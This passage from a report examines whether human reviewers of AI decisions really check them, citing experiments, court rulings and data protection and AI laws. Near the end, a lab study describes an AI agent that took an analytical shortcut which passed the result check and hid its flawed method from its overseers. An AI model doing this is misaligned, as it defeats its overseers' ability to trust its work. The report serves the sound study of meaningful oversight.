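In an early test of this idea, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's real score. He randomly gave the recruiters a perfect AI, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, a "bad" one that was right about 75% of the time, or none. They knew how accurate their AI was, had 12 practice rounds with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The recruiters always made the final decision, so the experiment tests how effort responds to the quality of an AI, not what happens when people lose authority.

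| | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seconds per application** | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| **Correct decisions** | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the bad AI spent much longer on each application than those with the good one, a statistically strong difference. They also made slightly more correct decisions, but that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The headline result, that people did better with the worse AI, rests on a second measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and on that measure the gap was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The benefit of the bad AI came mainly from more experienced recruiters. They were more willing to depart from the AI's advice, so they also did worse than novices when the AI was perfect.

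The times only partly support the theory in the title. Recruiters with a good AI took almost the same time as recruiters with none, though they should have taken less if a good AI makes people less attentive. Those with the bad AI took longer. Perhaps people are more careful when they know an adviser is unreliable, or perhaps it just takes longer to weigh advice they don't trust.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) makes a more damaging objection, which is that the recruiters would have done better on this task by always following the good AI. Its recommendations alone would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. Collins also notes several differences in how the instructions described the two systems. They said the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the bad one had performed "well" and made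 "some mistakes", so the wording may have had more effect than the accuracy figures. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

### What later studies found

A larger experiment supports the prediction about effort but not the case for a worse AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements were true, with the help of probability estimates from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the August 2026 revision, they report that people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it rated true and false equally likely. This fits the first condition in the 1997 model, since people have less to gain from checking an adviser who is probably right. But the lost effort did little harm, and more precise information from the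 AI still improved people's decisions on the whole, so Agarwal and colleagues found no reason to withhold it.

The participants' main mistake was to overestimate how good their own information was. This led them to override the AI when it was confident, although they would have been right more often if they had followed it. With the AI's help they were right 73.5% of the time, hardly better than the AI's 73.3% alone. The best arrangement the researchers found was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, which they predicted would raise accuracy to 75.1%. They also estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly better than the AI by itself.

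That doesn't resolve the problem in the director's case, where the AI's advice got worse without her knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues gave their participants well-calibrated estimates, so statements the AI rated 90% likely to be true were true about 90% of the time. People who check less when the AI is confident lose little as long as its confidence is justified. The experiment didn't test what participants would do if the AI's confidence stopped being justified.

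Paying people to stay alert can become very expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a firm pays a worker for every correct result, and he values the effort of a thorough check at $1. If the AI is wrong once in 20 cases, skipping the checks loses him only one fee in 20, so the fee has to be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the fee has to be at least $1,000, and the firm must pay it on every case. Most firms would rather accept the occasional error. Wharton's summary suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) similarly finds that workers can rationally delegate without enough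 checking, and that a better AI or stronger incentives won't always improve the work, because people may change how they divide it with the machine.

### Effort on one decision and skill over a career

All of this concerns how hard people work on the decision in front of them. The recruiters worked for about an hour, and the typical fact-checker finished in 44 minutes. A recruiter who spends 19 seconds on an application when she could have spent 30 hasn't forgotten how to read one, and she might read applications well the next day if the AI broke down.

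In the 1997 model, long-run skill would affect the director's cost of becoming informed, because a person who knows scanners well can assess a new one quickly. Aghion and Tirole model a single decision and hold that cost fixed. If years of relying on the software doubled it, she would become informed about 7% of the time instead of 14.5%. The harm would be greater after α had fallen to 0.2. Even if she noticed the fall at once, she would raise E only to about 0.41, instead of 0.81 at the original cost, and her payoff before effort costs would be 0.52 instead of 0.85. The doubling is only an assumption, and hour-long experiments can't show whether disuse raises the cost at all.

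If it does, the right to take a decision back loses much of its value. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI has replaced human expertise in a public body, the loss of capability and the money already spent limit the government's ability to renegotiate or revoke the arrangement. The law might still allow a minister to switch the system off, but the minister would need someone who could take over its work immediately.

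## What rubber-stamping is and how the law defines real review

A hospital director who approves whatever scanner her radiologist recommends may be acting sensibly, as Aghion and Tirole's model shows. But an auditor can't tell from her approvals alone whether she is rubber-stamping. The auditor would also need to know whether she would have refused a worse proposal.

This is stricter than asking whether she could have made a difference. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, says an overseer has "counterfactual influence" if her involvement could have changed the system's initial output. A clerk with an override button has that influence even if she would never press it.

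Some notation makes the problem easier to see. Let h be the share of bad proposals that a reviewer refuses, and f the share of good ones that she refuses. When she is rubber-stamping, h equals f, and usually both are close to zero. If a share p of all proposals is bad, her overall refusal rate is:

ph + (1 − p)f

An auditor often can't tell from the number of refusals whether a reviewer is checking the proposals. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer will probably refuse none of the first 500, and neither will a reviewer who approves everything without looking. Real figures are ambiguous too. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an external audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the software in 95% of cases. The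 officers may have been deferring to it, or it may have been right about 95% of the time.

### When nobody proposes anything objectionable

The reviewer herself may be the reason that p is low. A radiologist who expects the director to refuse anything over budget won't argue for an expensive scanner. The director then approves ten proposals out of ten, but her willingness to refuse has shaped all ten, and by the definition used here she isn't rubber-stamping. A director who would have signed anything also approves ten out of ten, but she has no influence on what is proposed.

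A new director who mistakes a powerful rubber stamp for a powerless one may start refusing good proposals to prove her independence. If she makes the opposite mistake, she may appoint people carelessly because she thinks she can always stop them later.

The radiologist holds back because he expects the director to refuse, so a director who would sign anything can still deter him as long as the radiologist doesn't know that. That protection could disappear the first time he submits something he expects the director to refuse.

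Political scientists faced the same puzzle when they asked whether the US Congress controls federal agencies. Congress held few hearings on what agencies did and confirmed their heads with little questioning, so many scholars concluded that the agencies ran themselves. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out that Congress would look just as idle if agencies feared for their budgets and did what the relevant committees wanted. To separate the two explanations, they looked at what happened when the committees changed, and found that the kinds of cases the Federal Trade Commission pursued varied with the political leanings of the senators who oversaw it. That is hard to explain if the senators had no influence.

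An auditor could try this elsewhere by checking whether proposals change when a strict reviewer replaces a lenient one. But other things tend to change at the same time. An election that brings in new senators may also bring in a new president, who appoints the commissioners. Terry Moe (1987) criticised Weingast and Moran's account for neglecting influences other than Congress.

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) added that Congress doesn't have to look for bad decisions itself. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, they distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators examine a sample of an agency's work, from "fire alarms", in which citizens and interest groups complain and legislators respond. Legislators who rely on fire alarms may seem inattentive but still have a good deal of control. However, fire alarms only work if people notice that a decision has harmed them and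 have the means to complain.

Deterrence is a much less likely explanation for rare overrides when the adviser is software. A program that sorts unemployed people into categories doesn't produce better results because a strict clerk is on duty. If clerks almost never override it, either it is nearly always right or they are letting its mistakes through. The exception is software trained on reviewers' approvals, which can learn to propose what reviewers accept. That improves its proposals only if the reviewers can tell good ones from bad.

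### Four tests and their weaknesses

The most direct test is to plant errors. In X-ray security screening, Threat Image Projection inserts realistic but fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals and shows the screener whether she caught each one. EDPS recommends it as a way to keep overseers alert. A job centre could similarly plant the file of an invented jobseeker whom the software had put in the wrong category. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch estimates h, and the share of sound cases they refuse gives f.

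The estimate covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, though. Reviewers may learn to recognise which cases are planted, or pay more attention because they know about the test. Somebody also has to intercept each planted case before it takes effect, which is difficult when decisions take effect immediately.

A second test is whether the reviewer's overrides were right. The World Economic Forum column *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time (roughly 640 scans) and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. Someone who overrode the tool at random would have been right only as often as the tool was wrong, so unless the tool was usually wrong, these radiologists were not rubber-stamping.

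But we can't tell from the figures how many errors the radiologists missed. They caught about 81% of the tool's mistakes if it made 700, but 19% if it made 3,000. To find out, somebody would have to check a sample of the scans on which the radiologists and the tool agreed. The test also needs a way to establish who was right. Doctors can often do that for a blood clot, but it is much harder to decide how much help an unemployed person should have had.

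Time per case is easy to measure, but while it can rule out real review, it can't confirm it. A reviewer who had no time to open the file can't have judged it, but one who spent ten minutes on it may still have checked it badly, like the overseers in *Looks Fine to Me* who ran tests that could not expose the defect. The minimum time also depends on the task. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

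Finally, an auditor can ask for reasons. A reviewer who can explain what would have changed her mind has probably looked at the case. But experts often recognise things they can't put into words, and a reviewer who hasn't looked can repeat the software's own explanation. And if an employer demands reasons only for refusals, approving becomes the easier choice. Alternatively, as EDPS suggests, reviewers can record their own decision before they see the machine's. This produces much better evidence but takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

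### Polish job centres and Cigna's doctors

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories by age, education, work history and other data. The category affected how much support a person received. Clerks had the formal authority to change it, but the Polish digital-rights foundation Panoptykon reported that they questioned fewer than one result in 100.

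That figure alone doesn't show rubber-stamping, for the reasons above. It might even understate the clerks' influence if some adjusted the answers they typed in to get the category they wanted. The working conditions EDPS describes are stronger evidence. Clerks had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the software presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Where a manager had prohibited them, it is fairly clear that a clerk who obeyed would have approved a bad result even if she had seen that it was bad.

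The American health insurer Cigna is a clearer case. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged requests for tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the denials in batches without opening the patients' records. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

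Most of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies, but that would only mean p was low. A doctor who hasn't opened a record can't notice that a patient had a good reason for the test, so h must have been close to zero for errors of that kind. The people who wrote the list had the real authority over these claims. Patients could appeal, which is a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, but ProPublica found a company document estimating that only 5% would.

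Neither case is good evidence that authority without competence becomes rubber-stamping. Cigna's reviewers were qualified doctors with the authority to approve claims, but they did not examine the files. The Polish clerks lacked training, but some also lacked real authority, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Competent people with authority will also rubber-stamp decisions if their employer wants them to. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, resembles the Cigna case. According to EDPS, its staff had the understanding and the theoretical power to override the notices, but management's targets rewarded the number they issued.

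### What counts as a human decision in data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Because of the word "solely", an organisation could try to avoid the rule by employing somebody to click "approve" and claiming that a human had decided. Laux describes critics' worry that nominal human involvement would be enough, so that software recommending which students to admit would escape the rule if an employee had the last word.

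European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidance adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The guidance requires oversight to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the review doesn't meet this standard, the decision still counts as automated, and the organisation can make it only under one of the exceptions.

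The guidance thus requires both competence and authority, which the rest of the law often treats separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives the practical reason, which is that an overseer needs the understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. The Polish clerks whose managers prohibited overrides would fail the authority condition. If the GDPR had applied to Cigna's doctors, they would probably have met both conditions but failed the third, because they didn't consider the data.

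The Court of Justice of the EU held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, however, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, since the lender often couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

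In this report's terms, the court based its ruling on SCHUFA's real authority rather than the lender's formal authority. It didn't specify how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly", though, and a lender's habit of following the score can be misleading evidence. A loan officer who examined every application thoroughly might still agree with a good score 98% of the time. The court didn't have to decide what would distinguish her from a colleague who followed the score without examining the applications.

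Britain, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, rewrote this part in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. The Act also allows solely automated decisions more freely, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. People can still contest such a decision and ask for human intervention. The new definition doesn't mention competence or authority, so for now, whether a reviewer needs them depends on how regulators and courts interpret "meaningful".

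### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems whether or not a human has the last word, so adding a human sign-off doesn't avoid it. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias and override the result. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

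The Act doesn't specify which qualifications count. Laux criticized the draft for this, though he added that a law covering so many sectors may not be able to do much better. The final wording is no more precise than the draft.

None of this binds anyone yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed them with six days to spare. The new dates, as set out in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), are:

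| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The duties do not apply to a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies it later or it is intended for public authorities. A private lender could therefore keep an old scoring system for years without having to meet Article 26(2), though the GDPR would still apply.

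None of the eight changes Orrick picks out as priorities rewrites Article 14 or Article 26(2), but the Omnibus did weaken a more general duty about people's abilities. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had enough "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The lawmakers' stated reason was that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller companies. An employer could now meet the duty by offering a course, even if the staff learned little from it.

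### Malaysia's proposed right to human review

Similar wording has spread beyond Europe. Under guidance from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, reviewers need "the authority and the competence to overturn the recommendation". In Malaysia, a March 2025 consultation proposed a right to have a human review an automated decision (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2025). The World Economic Forum column describes the proposal as a right to a reviewer with the authority and competence to overrule the machine.

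It isn't clear whether the guideline that the data protection commissioner issued in 2026 kept the right to human review. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Issuance of New Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment* lists human review among the "proposed rights". The same law firm's fuller summary, *Launch of Personal Data Protection Guideline for Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*, doesn't mention such a right, but lists having trained reviewers who are "proactive, purposeful, authoritative and competent" as a best practice for companies that use AI.

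The guideline isn't legally binding, but Hogan Lovells' *Malaysia issues three data protection risk management guides* (2026) treats it as a sign of how the regulator will judge compliance. Malaysia's data protection act has no specific provisions on automated decisions. A stronger duty may come from a bill that covers high-risk AI, including human oversight. The minister Gobind Singh Deo expects to introduce it in early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

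### Whether the reviewer has to stay competent

Suppose a bank appoints an experienced loan officer to review its software's decisions, and ten years later she can no longer tell a good application from a bad one. The European guidance on Article 22 requires a reviewer to have the competence to change the decision, so on a natural reading she no longer qualifies. But the guidance doesn't require the bank to test her, and a rejected applicant has no practical way to find out that she has lost the skill.

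Article 26(2) is less clear. It concerns the people to whom an organisation assigns oversight, and a bank could argue that it complied when it appointed her. A regulator could reply that the bank assigns her the task again every day. The reference to training doesn't settle this, because she may have completed hers in the first week. Article 4 is closer to a continuing duty, and the Omnibus's preamble mentions lifelong learning. But Article 4 concerns AI literacy, which mainly means understanding AI systems and their benefits and risks. She could know very well how scoring software fails and still have lost the ability to assess a borrower.

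Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, may go further. It bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that oversee AI, and the World Economic Forum columnist infers that letting people's judgment decline through over-reliance on AI may break the law. That is a broad reading, since neglecting a skill is quite different from disabling a mechanism.

The American mammography rules are more demanding than the GDPR, the AI Act or the British act because they require recent practice to read mammograms without supervision, but they too set no minimum score. To test for lasting competence, a law could require employers to plant errors regularly for reviewers to find and to keep the results. None of the three laws expressly requires such tests. The EDPS report recommends regular external audits and short checks with simulated anomalies, but it is advice and expressly offers no legal interpretation.

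## Do expert reviewers approve less blindly than unskilled ones?

None of these laws makes employers plant errors, but researchers have done it several times, mostly with doctors. Their experiments are the most direct test so far of the claim that authority without competence becomes rubber-stamping. The argument behind the claim is short:

1. A reviewer needs a reason to reject a recommendation.
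2. She needs competence to find one.
3. So a reviewer without competence will approve everything.

Both premises have gaps. A reviewer may reject a recommendation, whether or not it is bad, because she distrusts computers or because her manager likes to see a few rejections each month. She can also get a good reason to reject it from somebody else, as the hospital director did when she refused to sign without a binding quotation. A good experiment therefore has to measure how often reviewers reject good advice as well as bad, and compare reviewers of different skill levels.

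### Radiologists and an imaginary AI

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked, using standard categories. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the system did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the supposed system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

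| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch had expected bad suggestions to sway the less experienced readers in particular and was surprised that they also affected the very experienced ones. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A clinic that tested its radiologists only on images the software had read correctly therefore could not tell which of them could do without it.

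The inexperienced readers rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions and reached the right answer on about 20% of the images with wrong ones. They did not approve everything, so the argument's conclusion is false as worded. But they came fairly close to rubber-stamping, because their rejections had little to do with whether the advice was bad. They probably did somewhat better than chance, since a reader who rejected a wrong suggestion at random would often have chosen another wrong category. The very experienced readers rejected 18% of the correct suggestions and corrected 46% of the wrong ones, so they could clearly tell the two apart.

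*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the experiment measured how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not how they use a real product. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well each group would have read the images without suggestions.

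### Lay people, students and family doctors

A much larger study seems to make a stronger case for expertise. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and 153 primary care doctors to diagnose a wider range of skin conditions. Each participant saw 12 images. The AI was right on ten of them for the public and on about 9.5 on average for the doctors. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

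With the AI's help, the public's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Among those who read the language model's explanations, accuracy rose by 13 points when the AI was right and fell by 21 when it was wrong. Predictions without explanations had smaller effects (up 9 points and down 15). Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts judge an explanation against what they already know, but for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

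He may be right, but the doctors' scores are weak evidence for it. On their own, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A doctor who swapped her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis would have scored the same. The doctors also rejected a lot of good advice. With the AI's help, they put the right diagnosis first in about a third of cases and listed it among their top three in about 60%, although the AI was right nearly 80% of the time. They ignored so much good advice that they would have ignored some of the bad advice too.

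Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The share they classed as deferential was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the doctors. But they counted participants as deferential if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong. Students who rejected the AI's wrong diagnoses but proposed different wrong ones would have been included, so the measure partly reflects skill rather than deference. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* highlights the finding that the most deferential users were also the worst at the task without AI, but that finding has the same problem.

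Still, expert reviewers probably do approve less blindly in general. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more to output that is harder to check.

### Doctors who already had the right answer

Knowing how AI systems fail is a separate skill from medicine, and the EU's duty on AI literacy mainly concerns this skill. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen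 half of the doctors.

The doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, these doctors still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of those cases. The course evidently didn't stop them from ever being misled, but they avoided the errors most of the time. Because the trial varied only the advice, it can't show whether more senior doctors would have been misled less often.

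*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that competence is not enough. In the experiment, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw an AI's answer with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The experiment therefore shows whether a doctor knew the answer to each question before the AI could influence them.

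The AI raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer. Doctors who saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

These are small numbers, and some of the correct first answers were presumably lucky guesses. The sources may not have caused the switch either, because the AI's answer might have already persuaded the doctors, who then read the sources generously. Still, doctors whose first answer was correct gave it up about a third of the time, though they were free to keep it.

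### Whether it helps to judge first

All of Chanda's doctors recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, as EDPS recommends for reviewers and the MIT article on Xu's study suggests for users of medical AI. Evidently, answering first doesn't stop people from abandoning a correct answer. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of order by randomly assigning some participants to see the AI's suggestion first. Among doctors who read language-model explanations, this raised the share who counted as deferential by 19 percentage points. Among the public, the average rise was about 8 points, which could be chance. But participants in both groups had a second chance to decide, and by then their accuracy was the same in either order.

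*AI Consilium* (2026) describes another trial from this year, by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so there is little evidence so far that decisions are more accurate when doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion.

An auditor can't tell deference from an honest mistake without knowing how often reviewers make the same mistake unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant ran in the background every time, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of the consultations. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed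 with it in 55.8% of cases if they could see it, and in 38.8% if they couldn't. Much of what looked like deference was therefore doctors making the same mistake on their own. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.09), and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Reviewers who make a good machine worse

Reviewers can do harm by rejecting good advice as well as by following bad advice. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone for the finding that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate. Blind approval can't explain this, because a reviewer who approved everything would be exactly as accurate as the AI. Reviewers who do worse must be overruling the AI in some cases where it is right.

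Suppose a machine is wrong in a share p of cases. A reviewer puts right a share h of its errors and spoils a share f of its correct answers. She improves on the machine only if:

ph > (1 − p)f

If the machine is wrong one time in ten, a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to make a correct answer wrong for her review to improve accuracy. The table below applies this to the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. The first column of figures uses the experiment's error rate of 30%. The second assumes an error rate of 10% and the same behavior from the radiologists, although they might have trusted better suggestions more.

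| | Correct if 30% of suggestions are wrong | Correct if 10% of suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestions alone** | 70% | 90% |
| **Inexperienced radiologists** | 62% | 74% |
| **Moderately experienced radiologists** | 64% | 76% |
| **Very experienced radiologists** | 71% | 79% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the machine's suggestions, and only slightly. If the machine had been better, they too would have made the results worse, even though their skill had not declined.

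Chanda's doctors were in that position. The published counts imply that the AI alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who used it. The doctors corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors but got 67 questions wrong that it had answered correctly. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* had a similar result. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

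So deferring to an AI can be sensible. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that whether a clinician should give an AI's recommendation more weight than her own assessment depends on how good the recommendation is and on her reasons for accepting it. But the AI may get worse without anyone noticing, as with the hospital director's purchasing software.

### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

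Unlike doctors, judges often overrule machines. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. From 2016 to 2020, the American city they studied used an algorithm to score each defendant's risk of misconduct and recommend whether to release them, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

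A judge who overrules recommendations at random fits the definition of rubber-stamping, even if she overrules them often, as does a doctor who rejects reports at random. These judges had legal training and full authority, but they lacked skill at predicting how defendants would behave, which is different from knowing the law.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so the skill exists, but being a judge doesn't guarantee it. Judges may also have had other aims in some of the overrides that look like failures. A judge who releases a risky defendant so that he can look after his children may have predicted the risk correctly and decided it was worth taking.

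### Time, information and blame

Bail also shows how incentives can change decisions when skill stays the same. The economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even where the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so better information can't fully explain the effect. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant then commits a crime. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges under heavy caseloads and public scrutiny cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

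More training would do little for a reviewer in that situation, and even less for Cigna's doctors, who had about a second per claim. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets also make it rational to go along with a system that usually helps. He reports that in his own experiments, people who had come to rely on AI for direct answers later missed even obvious errors, though the article is an opinion piece and gives few details of the experiments.

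Information can make up for some missing skill. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those who saw only an AI's answer recovered from its errors 27.5% of the time and agreed with its correct answers 62.5% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation from a language model did so 47.5% and 89.2% of the time. By contrast, Xu's lay participants became worse at resisting wrong advice when they read such explanations. A likely reason is that readers can check an argument about a logic question against the text, but need a trained eye to check whether the border of a mole is irregular. It is still unclear whether checking a result generally takes the skill to produce it.

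Doctors can benefit from extra information too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors with AI training, ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9. They had a better warning but were no more skilled than the other doctors. Because the warning came from other models, it would help little against an error that all of the models shared.

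### Scientists who supervise AI agents

An agent's supervisor has to judge a long series of actions rather than a single recommendation. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Data & Society observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents perform routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results.

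That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's figures fell within the permitted margin and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they checked how the agent had done the work. They needed to know the proper method to spot the problem, but that knowledge hadn't helped them while they looked only at the result.

The laboratory's lead researcher also has a quick check for another task, tracking the flies' legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their traces on a graph don't, something has gone wrong. The check takes him moments, and a person who knew nothing about flies wouldn't think of it. But it can't catch every error. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, and if an agent mixes them up, every label may shift by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

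Even an expert sometimes couldn't keep up with the logs that AI agents produce. Data & Society describes a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Reading that log would probably take longer than looking up the birthplaces. Companies often give users a confirmation prompt instead of a usable account of what the agent has done, because the prompt is easier to add. Users then have to approve actions without the evidence they need to judge them. Data & Society recommends that organisations assign oversight only when reviewers have the time, training, authority and domain expertise to make it meaningful.

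This fieldwork had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many more errors a novice would have missed. But it is consistent with the missed defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

### How much competence a reviewer needs

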